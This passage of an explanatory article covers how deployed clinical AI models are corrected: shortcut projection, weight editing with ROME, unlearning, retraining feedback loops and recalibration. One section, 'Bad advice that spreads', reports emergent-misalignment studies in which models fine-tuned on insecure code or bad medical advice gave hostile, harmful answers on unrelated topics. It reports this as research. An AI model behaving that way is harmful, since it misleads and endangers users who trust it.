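| Only for linked diagnoses | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
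| Only if the detector finds the artefact | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Only if both hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Projecting every image reduced the networks' accuracy on clean images by between 16 and 34 percentage points. For EfficientNet-B0, this means at least 338 of every 1,000 clean images became negative flips. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive findings that are correct, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. A network that labelled nearly every lesion a harmless mole, the most common diagnosis in the collection, would get roughly that score averaged over all diagnoses. The edited network had probably stopped recognising most skin cancers, though this isn't obvious from its accuracy of 51.5%.

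Bareeva and colleagues traced the damage to overlapping directions. Clean photographs of pale skin or white patches also gave strong signals along the reflection's direction, and these features may matter for the diagnosis. The calculated direction was also imprecise. When they added a reflection to a photograph, the signals moved in a direction whose average cosine with the calculated one was at most 0.62. Projection removes only the part of a change along the calculated direction, so at a cosine of 0.62, more than three quarters of the change's length would remain. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the added reflection hid part of the photograph.

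Applying the projection conditionally prevented most of the damage to clean images, but it often left the shortcut in place. For VGG16, projecting every image raised accuracy on the images with added reflections from 20.1% to 56.8%, while requiring both conditions raised it only to 27.4%. An image that needs correcting can fail to meet the conditions. Bareeva and colleagues write that the conditional method consistently beat the original networks on these images, but for ResNet18 one version did worse than the original and another did about as well.

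On images with real artefacts, the edits brought little benefit. ResNet18 had 80.4% correct before and after full projection, and VGG16 fell slightly from 78.6% to 76.8%. EfficientNet-B0 fell from 83.9% to between 59% and 61% with every version of the edit, so even a conditional edit can harm the patients it applies to. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 56 images, where each image counts for almost two points. Some loss is expected because the shortcut usually led to the right diagnosis in this collection. The correction can only help where the artefact doesn't reliably predict the diagnosis, for example at a clinic that also puts band-aids on melanomas.

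Anders and colleagues had seen almost no change on everyday photographs without the artefact, probably partly because they removed one artefact at a time. In another of Bareeva and colleagues' experiments, on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, removing ten background objects at once cut VGG16's accuracy from 91.8% to 4.6%. Limiting the projection to the affected category kept accuracy at 91.8%.

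### When another shortcut gets stronger

A network that has learned one shortcut has often learned others, and removing one can make it depend more on the rest. In the drain example, suppose a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray adds 3 to the untreated patient's disease score of 10, which is 23% of the total. If projecting out the drain cuts the disease score to 6.4 but leaves the marker's 3 points unchanged, the marker then supplies 32% of the total.

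Training can make this much worse, because the weights adapt to whatever still predicts the label. To measure the effect, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of pictures in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each shows a car against a background with another object beside it, and the network has to classify the car as a city car or a country car. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A country car, for instance, usually stood on a forest road beside a cow.

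Li and colleagues then corrected the network for the object but not for the background. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when one of the two clues was misleading, compared with ordinary pictures.

| Correction for the object | Loss when the object misleads | Loss when the background misleads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Retrain only the last layer | 8.6 | 19.1 |
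| Retrain the whole network on balanced groups | None (gain of 2.5) | 60.2 |

Full retraining removed the first shortcut and made the second 3.9 times as harmful. Retraining only the last layer, which is closer to an edit, weakened the object shortcut by about a fifth and strengthened the background shortcut by about a quarter. When Li and colleagues gave the training methods information about both shortcuts, all four methods reduced the losses from both, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

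None of these pictures is medical, and the exact factors are weak evidence about X-rays. The practical difficulty also applies to medical algorithms, though, because a manufacturer can only correct for the shortcuts it knows about. A test that only checks whether the network still relies on chest drains would pass a network that had switched to relying on hospital markers.

A small correction may also fail to remove the shortcut it targets. *S²COPE* (2026) studied skin images in which coloured calibration patches tended to appear beside benign lesions. Adding a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that the model had classified correctly. The researchers filtered out training images with patches and retrained only the final classifier, leaving the large image model beneath it unchanged. The error rate only fell to 59.9%. The filter had missed about a sixth of the images with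 patches, which may explain part of the remaining errors.

### Writing a new fact into a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. If it learned from old guidelines that a drug is safe in severe kidney failure, it may keep saying so after the guidelines change. Its developer could retrain it or try to overwrite this one claim.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), the best-known way to edit a model's weights directly. ROME treats one layer of the model as a store of associations. When the text mentions drug A, the preceding layers produce a characteristic list of signals, called the key. The layer multiplies the key by its weights W to produce another list, called the value, which influences what the model writes about the drug.

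The edit has three steps. The engineer first records the key k* for drug A, averaged over several sentences that mention the drug. A search program then finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, the engineer changes the weights so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (u·k*)

The bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. The list u determines which other keys the edit affects, and ᵀ means that it is written as a row. The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key k, the value changes by

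(v* − Wk*) × (u·k) / (u·k*)

In the simplest version, u is k*, so every other drug's value changes in proportion to how much its key overlaps with drug A's.

In an invented example with two signals, the value is a single score, and the model calls a drug safe in kidney failure if the score is above 3. The keys are (1, 0) for drug A, (0.6, 0.8) for drug B and (0, 1) for drug C, and the weights are (5, 2.5). Drugs A and B both score 5 and drug C scores 2.5, so the model calls A and B safe and C unsafe. Only the answer for A is wrong, and the manufacturer wants to lower A's score to 1.

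| Version | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5 (safe) | 5 (safe) | 2.5 (unsafe) |
| Simplest edit, u = (1, 0) | 1 (unsafe) | 2.6 (unsafe) | 2.5 (unsafe) |
| Edit that protects drug B, u = (1, −0.75) | 1 (unsafe) | 5 (safe) | 5.5 (safe) |

The simplest edit lowers drug A's score by 4 and drug B's by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the model now wrongly calls B unsafe. Choosing a different u leaves B's score unchanged but raises drug C's by 3, so the model now recommends C, which is dangerous. With only two weights, an edit that fixes A can protect B or C but not both.

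Real layers have far more weights, but they also hold far more facts. ROME uses a large sample of ordinary text to choose u so that the layer's outputs for the most common keys change least. Facts about a rare drug probably get the least protection, because the drug seldom appears in such a sample.

### Testing an edited fact

Researchers usually judge such edits by four measures. The examples continue with drug A.

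| Measure | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edited question gets the new answer | Is drug A safe in severe kidney failure? |
| Generalisation | The same question in other words gets it too | Can someone whose kidneys have failed take drug A? |
| Locality | Answers that should stay the same do so | Is drug B safe in severe kidney failure? |
| Portability | Answers that follow from the new fact change with it | Which of this patient's tablets should stop before dialysis? |

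Locality is the measure closest to a count of side effects, but it depends on which questions the tester picks. In the invented example, the simplest edit would get a perfect locality score if the tester asked about drug C and zero if the tester asked about drug B. A useful test therefore focuses on drugs with similar names, uses or chemistry, whose keys are likely to overlap most with the edited drug's key.

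Portability matters at least as much in medicine. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a benchmark for editing medical knowledge in language models, found that existing methods mostly produced superficial memorisation that failed in new scenarios. A model with this weakness might seem corrected because it answers, when asked directly, that drug A is unsafe in kidney failure, yet still include the drug in a treatment plan for a patient on dialysis.

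Repeated edits can also interfere with each other. Suppose the manufacturer makes the simplest edit to drug A, finds that drug B's score is now wrong, and restores it to 5 with a second edit. Because the keys overlap, the second edit also raises drug A's score from 1 to 2.44 and drug C's from 2.5 to 4.42. This partly undoes the first edit, and the model now classifies drug C as safe although neither edit targeted it. The manufacturer would have to retest all earlier corrections after every edit. Solving for several facts together avoids some of this conflict, but each additional fact leaves less freedom to protect the others.

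### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour well outside that subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

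The researchers chose these training examples because they were harmful, so the experiments don't suggest that a manufacturer's model would turn hostile if it were fine-tuned on accurate advice about kidney failure. In one of Betley and colleagues' comparisons, the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and the fine-tuned models did not develop the wider problem. The apparent intent of the examples seems to have mattered more than their technical content.

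The experiments are still relevant to corrections because they show that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a clinical chatbot on a few hundred answers about one drug should therefore test it on other subjects too. It also has good reason to check who wrote the answers, since careless or malicious ones could do more harm than the same number of wrong labels in an intensive-care alarm.

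### Making a model forget patients

Sometimes the problem lies in particular training records. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, describe a sepsis model whose outcome labels turn out to be wrong and a patient who withdraws consent. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen those records. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without them, but this can take days or weeks for a large model and, like any retraining, flips some predictions at random. Approximate methods estimate how the records changed the weights and try to reverse those changes.

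Unlearning can remove too much or too little of what a model has learned. Porter and colleagues warn that a skin-cancer model made to forget melanoma cases from one group of patients might do worse for other patients with similar skin. In a project that outlined the prostate on scans from several hospitals, the model kept much of its performance on the withdrawn data after simple fine-tuning, while full retraining reduced that performance substantially.

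A manufacturer can prepare for requests to delete a patient's records by dividing the records among several smaller models and averaging their scores. With ten models, the manufacturer retrains only the one that learned from the deleted records. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a change in one model can move the average by at most 0.1, and only patients whose average score is within 0.1 of the threshold can become negative flips. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the records, which may make the whole system less accurate from the start.

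Unlearning is also the wrong remedy for some errors. If the sepsis model's labels were wrong but its patients were typical, unlearning those patients' records would discard good measurements along with the bad labels. Porter and colleagues therefore distinguish unlearning from relabelling, recalibration and the removal of faulty inputs, and note that a repair may need more than one. For language models that look up documents before answering, they point to the simpler option of keeping changeable information in the documents and correcting or deleting it there. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may still hold an older version of the same fact.

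Porter and colleagues found few examples of unlearning in actual use. The clearest were commercial image generators from which certain artists' styles or adult content had been removed, and research projects in which hospitals withdrew their scans from a shared model. Neither involved an authorised medical device, and no manufacturer seems to have announced that it corrected one by editing. Wu and colleagues found that the FDA's public files don't always include how a model has changed, so such a correction could go unnoticed.

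## What new errors appear once the corrected model is in use?

A corrected model can pass tests on stored records and still cause new errors on the ward, because it had no influence on what happened to the patients in those records. Once a hospital installs the model, staff act on its scores, and their actions change the outcomes that the manufacturer may later use for retraining. Staff also have habits and alarm settings that suited the old version.

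### Treatment that hides the risk

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of measurements have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. A model trained on records from before its release gives them a score of 0.4. Staff treat everyone who scores above 0.3, and the treatment halves the risk, so the hospital's new records show 20% of these patients deteriorating.

The manufacturer then retrains the model on the new records, perhaps to correct an unrelated error, and the new version gives the same patients a score of 0.2. That score is correct for patients who receive the treatment, but staff take it as a reason not to treat, and the risk returns to 40%. Held-out records from the same period wouldn't reveal the problem, because 20% of those patients deteriorated too.

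Doctors' treatment decisions can also create true but misleading correlations in training data, even when no model is in use. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a well-known case from 2015, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because fewer of them had died in its training data. The usual explanation is that hospitals already gave these patients more intensive care. A risk score in daily use makes such correlations more likely because it directs treatment to the patients it rates as high risk.

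### What repeated retraining does

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this cycle mathematically. They call it naive updating when a developer refits a score to new data and ignores the old score's influence on treatment. In simplified form, let r be the score that one version gives to a certain kind of patient, and h(r) the risk that remains after staff have responded to that score. If every version fits its data perfectly, then

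next version's score = h(r)

Patients with higher scores get more treatment, which lowers their risk, so h(r) falls as r rises. Liley and colleagues proved that, under conditions of this kind, only one score satisfies h(r) = r, and the scores from successive versions of the model either converge or end up alternating between two values.

The table shows both outcomes for patients with an untreated risk of 40%. In the middle column, staff treat everyone who scores above 0.3, as before. Because treatment starts abruptly at that threshold, no score matches the risk that results from acting on it, and successive versions of the model alternate forever between high and low scores. In the right-hand column, staff treat patients more intensively the higher their score, r, which leaves a risk of 0.4 × (1 − r).

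| Version | Score if staff treat everyone above 0.3 | Score if treatment increases with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The scores can only converge or alternate between two values, because applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one. If version 3 scores lower than version 1, version 5 can't score higher than version 3, and so on. The scores of the odd-numbered versions therefore move in only one direction, as do those of the even-numbered versions. Since every score stays between 0 and 1, each series approaches a limit. The scores converge if the two limits are equal and alternate if they differ.

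Liley and colleagues argue that neither alternation nor convergence is desirable. Convergence can harm patients even when the scores are accurate. In the right-hand column, the scores settle at about 0.286, and 28.6% of these patients do deteriorate. Under version 1, only 24% did, because the higher score brought them more treatment.

A method that fits the new records better can even produce a larger error once staff act on the score. Suppose staff treat every patient who scores above 0.3, and a crude method learns so little from the new records that version 2 still gives a score of 0.35. Staff continue to treat, 20% of the patients deteriorate, and the score is wrong by 15 percentage points. A method that fits the new records perfectly gives 0.2, so staff stop treating, 40% deteriorate, and the score is wrong by 20 points.

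Keeping the old records reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the manufacturer pools equal numbers of old and new records, the score becomes 0.3, which is no longer above the threshold.

### How large the effect might be

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use of predictive models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*). They varied how often staff followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity after one retraining. If these are percentage points, a hospital would get 81 to 351 more false alarms for every 900 patients who survive.

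Using one model can also spoil the training data of another. When Vaid and colleagues trained a new model to predict death after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, the new model lost 8% to 15% specificity. When both models were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A manufacturer's correction may therefore go wrong because of another company's device, and the manufacturer can hardly test for this in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

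The closest evidence from a real ward comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) asked whether retraining it would be safe in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They surveyed clinicians and checked patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

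Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining, assuming that alerts prevented the outcome in 10%, 30% or 50% of the patients who would otherwise have had it. The 10% setting matched CHARTwatch best. They concluded that a single retraining would change CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up. For example, if each retraining lowered the AUROC by 0.01, ten would lower it from 0.85 to 0.75.

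These results don't contradict the much larger losses that Vaid and colleagues found, because specificity at a high fixed sensitivity can fall substantially while AUROC changes little. The damage also depends on how often an alert changes what happens to a patient, and an alert that the clinician already expected probably changes little. An alarm that saves more patients does more damage to its future training data, which is why *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an article from the University of Michigan, calls such models "victims of their own success".

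The Toronto study is a conference poster about one hospital. It used real staff responses but simulated the retraining, so it doesn't show that a retrained model harmed patients. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a real case in which a hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, but it did so because alert patterns had changed, not because the model had been corrected.

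### False alarms that come true

Successful treatment makes a correct risk score look wrong, because the predicted harm doesn't happen. Acting on a score can also hide a mistake. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that mistakenly rates a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease, and the patient dies. The record now matches the model's prediction, so retraining reinforces the mistake. Adam and colleagues call this error amplification.

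The invented figures for the intensive-care alarm illustrate how misleading the records can become. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who would survive with full treatment. In the worst case, doctors stop treating all 90, and they all die.

| Measure | Against what would have happened with full treatment | Against the hospital's records |
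|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 170 of 190 (89%) |
| Specificity | 810 of 900 (90%) | 810 of 810 (100%) |

The model has caused 90 deaths, yet it looks better in the records than before. A silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't see the results, can't detect these deaths either, because hidden scores don't affect treatment.

To study error amplification over time, Adam and colleagues used about 31,000 intensive-care records to train models that predict death within 48 hours. They updated the models with each year's data and tested them on the next year's. They assumed that every false alarm became a recorded death, as if no doctor ever overruled the model. The simulation therefore shows what makes error amplification better or worse, but not how much of it a hospital should expect.

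The threshold with the best initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A threshold that wrongly flagged only 9% had a slightly lower initial score, but with it the models performed better on average after the first few years, because fewer wrong labels entered the training data.

When the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, neural networks with several layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although the largest network would eventually have outperformed it with correct labels. At 10%, the difference was unclear. A network flexible enough to work for two groups of patients can also memorise false labels. Two standard ways of limiting that flexibility (randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights) substantially reduced the deterioration.

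Adam and colleagues also compared frequent small updates with less frequent large ones, using data on people's incomes. Update frequency made no significant difference when they kept all the old data. When they discarded older records as new ones arrived, frequent updates did more harm, because false labels made up a growing share of the remaining data.

### Repairing the training data

A manufacturer can leave out from the training data any records that the old model may have influenced. In Adam and colleagues' intensive-care simulation, dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged worked better than the other remedies they tried. Identifying only the false labels was much harder, and on a set of credit records none of their methods did better than chance. But a manufacturer that drops all flagged patients has few recent records of high-risk patients, the group that matters most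 for an alarm.

Colacci and colleagues dropped only the patients who had an alert and then no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. They report that this may reduce the bias. It could also distort the probabilities. Of 100 treated patients in the first example, 20 deteriorate and 80 don't. Removing the 80 leaves a group in which everyone deteriorates, so a model trained only on those records would predict a risk of 100% instead of 40%. The model might still rank patients well, but the manufacturer would have to recalibrate its scores.

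Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to record when a model was used. Useful records would include the score, whether anyone saw it, and which treatment followed. The manufacturer could then try to estimate the risk with and without treatment, but only if some comparable patients went untreated. If staff treat everyone who scores above 0.3, the manufacturer can't tell from the records what would have happened to those patients without treatment. If staff leave only the patients who look well untreated, going without treatment will seem safer than it is.

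Clinicians could also record their own opinion before they see a prediction and again just afterwards. Adam and colleagues propose this for a random sample of patients, because asking about everyone would disrupt the work. The difference between the two opinions shows how much the model influenced the clinician. The manufacturer can then exclude from the next update any predictions that seem unreliable.

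Another remedy, which Liley and colleagues discuss, is to leave a random group of patients unscored. They receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. The ethical objection is that these patients lose whatever benefit the score would have brought.

Suppose the hospital in the first example has 1,000 patients with an untreated risk of 40% and hides the scores of 50 of them. If those 50 then go untreated, 20 deteriorate instead of 10. Retraining that stopped treatment for all 1,000 would cause 200 additional cases, so the unscored group could prevent much more harm than it causes. But the ten additional patients who deteriorate don't benefit from this. A group of 50 is also so small that the manufacturer could only estimate the untreated risk as between roughly 26% and 54%. The objection to hiding scores is much weaker if nobody knows whether the score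 helps patients, because going without it may do no harm.

### A better model and a worse team

Even if the manufacturer never uses the hospital's new records, a correction can disrupt how staff work with the model. Clinicians who have used an alarm for months learn where it tends to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a more accurate version can then make the person and model less accurate together.

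Suppose the old version of an alarm is right about all 800 ordinary patients on a ward but only about 100 of the 200 patients with kidney disease. The staff know this, so they ignore the alarm for kidney patients and judge those cases themselves, getting 180 right. After the manufacturer corrects the error, the new version is right about 190 kidney patients but wrong about 40 of the ordinary patients, whom the old version got right. These 40 new errors are negative flips.

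| | Model alone | Staff and model together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 of 1,000 right | 800 + 180 = 980 right |
| New version, old habits | 950 of 1,000 right | 760 + 180 = 940 right |
| New version, staff trust every result | 950 of 1,000 right | 760 + 190 = 950 right |

The team now performs four percentage points worse, even though the model has improved by five. Telling staff that they can now trust the alarm for kidney patients recovers only one of those four points. The old errors all occurred in a group that staff could recognise, but the new ones are scattered among patients whom nobody thinks to check. Staff may also have no way of knowing what an update has changed, which *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls update opacity.

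Haimerl similarly argues that intensive care staff adapt their expectations to how an alarm behaves, and that those expectations may be wrong after the algorithm changes or when a nurse arrives from a hospital where the alarm behaves differently. He adds that a more reliable alarm may make staff less attentive. If an alarm catches 80 of 100 deteriorating patients and nurses notice 12 of the other 20, eight are missed. If a new version catches 90 but nurses notice only one of the other ten, nine are missed.

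Haimerl gives no measurements to support these arguments. In the Toronto survey, clinicians' agreement with an alert was associated with what they did next, which supports part of the reasoning. An alarm they no longer trust could therefore lose much of its effect even if its predictions improve. But Colacci and colleagues studied one version of CHARTwatch, so we can't tell from their survey how clinicians respond when the version changes.

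### A threshold chosen for the old version

A correction can shift all patients' scores slightly up or down. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters if a hospital keeps its old threshold. In breast screening, for example, it can change the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests.

Suppose a programme recalls every woman who scores at least 0.6, and the old version gives 400 of 10,000 women such a score. The new version ranks the women in the same order but multiplies everyone's odds of cancer by 1.5. A woman who used to score 0.5 had odds of 1 to 1. Her odds are now 1.5 to 1, which is a score of 0.6, so the programme recalls her. The numbers of women in the table are invented.

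| Odds in the new version | Old score that now leads to a recall | Women recalled at 0.6 | Threshold that restores 400 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 400 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 times as high | 0.50 | 700 | 0.69 |
| Two thirds as high | 0.69 | 250 | 0.50 |

In the second row, 300 more women have to return for tests. In the third, 150 women are no longer recalled, and any cancers among them may go undetected for longer. Neither change is evidence of how well the new version recognises cancer.

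Rebalancing caused a large shift of this kind in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian tumour models. A hospital that installed a rebalanced model without changing its threshold would have detected more malignant tumours, but it would also have sent many more women with benign tumours to specialists.

The manufacturer can run both versions on the same recent images and choose a new threshold that gives the old recall rate. This keeps the workload stable, but it doesn't ensure that the same women are recalled, because a real update also changes how they are ranked. It can even work against the correction. If the new version rightly gives higher scores to women whose cancers the old one missed, keeping the total at 400 means other women are no longer recalled.

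The manufacturer can adjust only the thresholds it knows about. A hospital may have written its own rule that pages an emergency team when the score is above 0.8, or passed the score to another program designed for the old range. Unless somebody changes the rule or program after the update, it will keep applying the old cut-offs to the new scores.

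## How can a correction be kept from changing more than it should?

A correction that changes fewer results has fewer chances to create new errors. The mildest options are to apply a formula to the model's scores, or to leave the model unchanged and handle the affected patients separately. Retraining can fix more kinds of error, but it can change every patient's score, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the new version close to the old one.

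### Recalibration

Recalibration turns the old score p into a new score p′ using two fitted numbers, a and b:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With b = 1, the formula multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which helps if all the scores are too high or all are too low. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes the scores less extreme, which helps if the high ones are too high and the low ones too low.

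| Old score | a = −0.69, b = 1 (halves the odds) | a = 0, b = 0.5 (less extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The patients keep their old order in both columns. A higher score always has a higher logit, and multiplying logits by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which of two is larger. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and the manufacturer can work out in advance whose alarms will change. If the intensive-care alarm keeps its threshold of 0.6 after the odds are halved, it stops sounding only for patients who used to score between 0.60 and 0.75.

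For the same reason, recalibration can't fix a wrong ranking. Suppose an untreated patient who is about to deteriorate scores 0.3 and a stable patient scores 0.4. The stable patient will still score higher for any a and any positive b the manufacturer chooses.

The manufacturer could fit a separate a and b for untreated patients. This would lift the whole group relative to everyone else, much as the separate thresholds do for patients without laboratory results. But it would lift the group's stable patients too, and it would need enough new records from the group to fit the two numbers reliably.

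### Choosing how much to refit

If recalibration isn't enough, the next step for a regression model is to refit all its coefficients (the weights on its inputs). *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to choose the least extensive update that the new data support. The procedure compares four versions of the model: the original, one with only *a* re-estimated, one with *a* and *b* re-estimated, and one with every coefficient refitted.

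A version with more adjustable numbers always fits the new records at least as well, so the procedure uses a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the fit has improved by more than chance would explain. It has up to three steps:

1. Compare the full refit with the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the full refit with the version that changes only a. If the refit isn't significantly better, change only a.
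3. Otherwise, compare the full refit with the version that changes a and b. If the refit isn't significantly better, change a and b. If it is, refit everything.

One example is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning that it grows slowly and may never cause harm. The model was developed using data from hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions were far too low. The best single correction was to add 2.58 to everyone's log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 13 and raises a predicted 10% to 59%.

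The full refit easily beat the original model in the first step. In the second, its advantage over changing only *a* was 7.3 on the test's scale, about the same as the average of 7 expected from adding seven useless numbers, so the procedure changed only *a*. A manufacturer that had stopped after the first comparison would have refitted the whole model. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that this would have made its predictions too extreme for new patients and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.75.

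The procedure allows larger changes to a model when the sample is larger. It selected a full refit for a model predicting death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, and for a model predicting serious infection, tested on 2,019 feverish children. In each case the AUROC rose by only 0.01. The procedure's test measures overall fit and doesn't count negative flips, so a manufacturer could follow the procedure correctly and still accept many new errors for a very small gain.

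Later comparisons also favour small updates when new data are scarce. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) simulated six years of updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The table shows the AUROC over all six years when each update used only data from patients since the previous update.

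| Policy | Update every three months | Update every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Change a only | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.575 | 0.602 |
| Refit every coefficient | 0.570 | 0.601 |

Three months of data contained about 60 deaths, too few to refit 15 numbers well. The closed testing procedure should have protected the model from this, but it chose a full refit five times in 24 quarters, and each later update started from the result. Changing a alone worked well partly because the main problem was one it can repair, since the death rate had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%. (The small rise in AUROC doesn't contradict the rule about ranking. Each quarter had its own a, so patients from different quarters could change places.)

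Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found the same pattern in a score built on American school students' answers from 2015. Its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 through 2023, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. With 250 new records, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and changing only *a* did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. Even that small correction needed a fair amount of data, meeting the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 new records and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

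Recalibration is not always enough. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that simple recalibration is difficult when the inputs have different effects in the new population, and that researchers may then have to refit individual coefficients. A mix of recalibration and retraining may work best over several years. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure, for which a monitoring system prompted one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. This gave better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

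### Rules around the model

A manufacturer can also leave the model as it is and handle the affected patients differently. It can run their data through a second model, require a person to check their results, or restrict the device's indication (the stated patients and purposes it is meant for). This works even if nobody knows the cause of the error, as long as the manufacturer can identify the patients it affects. Everyone else should get the same result as before.

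New errors arise at the boundary between the two groups. Suppose the intensive-care alarm sends untreated patients to a second model. If a nurse gives a drug at 2:00 and records it at 2:40, the second model scores the patient for those 40 minutes even though the patient's blood pressure already reflects the drug. When the record arrives, the software switches models and the score might drop from 0.7 to 0.4 within a minute. Staff could easily mistake the drop for a recovery.

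Sending patients to the wrong model can affect the larger group most. If 300 patients are untreated, 700 are treated, and the software missorts 5% of each group, 15 untreated patients stay with the faulty old model. But 35 treated patients, most of whom the old model probably classified correctly, go to a model trained without patients like them. That second model also has fewer training records, so its scores will vary more between retrainings. Unless both models are well calibrated, a threshold of 0.6 will mean a different risk in each.

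A manual check avoids the need for the second model but takes staff time. If the alarm is silent for 270 untreated patients and 18 of them are deteriorating, a nurse has to check 15 patients on average to find one who is deteriorating. That leaves less time for other patients, and nurses may become careless when nearly every check finds nothing.

Restricting the alarm's indication costs the manufacturer least, but unless the software enforces the restriction, staff on a busy ward may keep using the alarm for everyone. If staff follow the restriction, untreated patients no longer receive the alarm's false reassurance, but they also lose its correct warnings.

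Rules also accumulate as more errors are corrected, so a patient who is untreated, over 80 and on dialysis may meet the conditions of three separate corrections. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and a manufacturer is unlikely to have test patients for most of those combinations.

### Retraining close to the old version

If the error is in the ranking and affects patients whom no rule can identify, the manufacturer probably has to retrain the algorithm. Three methods are meant to limit the new errors that retraining causes. The results for all three are early, and only one method was developed and tested on clinical data.

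Yan and colleagues, who proposed the negative flip rate, also proposed a way to reduce it, called positive-congruent training. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the labels. Their most effective version adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

loss = ordinary loss + (1 + 5c) × distance between the new and old outputs

Here c is 1 for a training example that the old model got right and 0 for one it got wrong, so the penalty for moving away from a correct old answer is six times the penalty for moving the same distance from a wrong one. In a network retrained on the same photographs, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%.

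Penalising changes to the old model's wrong answers discourages the changes that a correction needs, but it also helps to prevent new errors. When Yan and colleagues applied the penalty only to photographs that the old model had classified correctly, the negative flip rate fell only to 5.25%. They explain that the new network has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all the examples in order to reproduce it. A manufacturer could try removing the penalty just for the patients it wants to help, but they didn't test this. When they raised the penalty's strength from 5 to 20, the network made more errors overall and more new ones than without any penalty.

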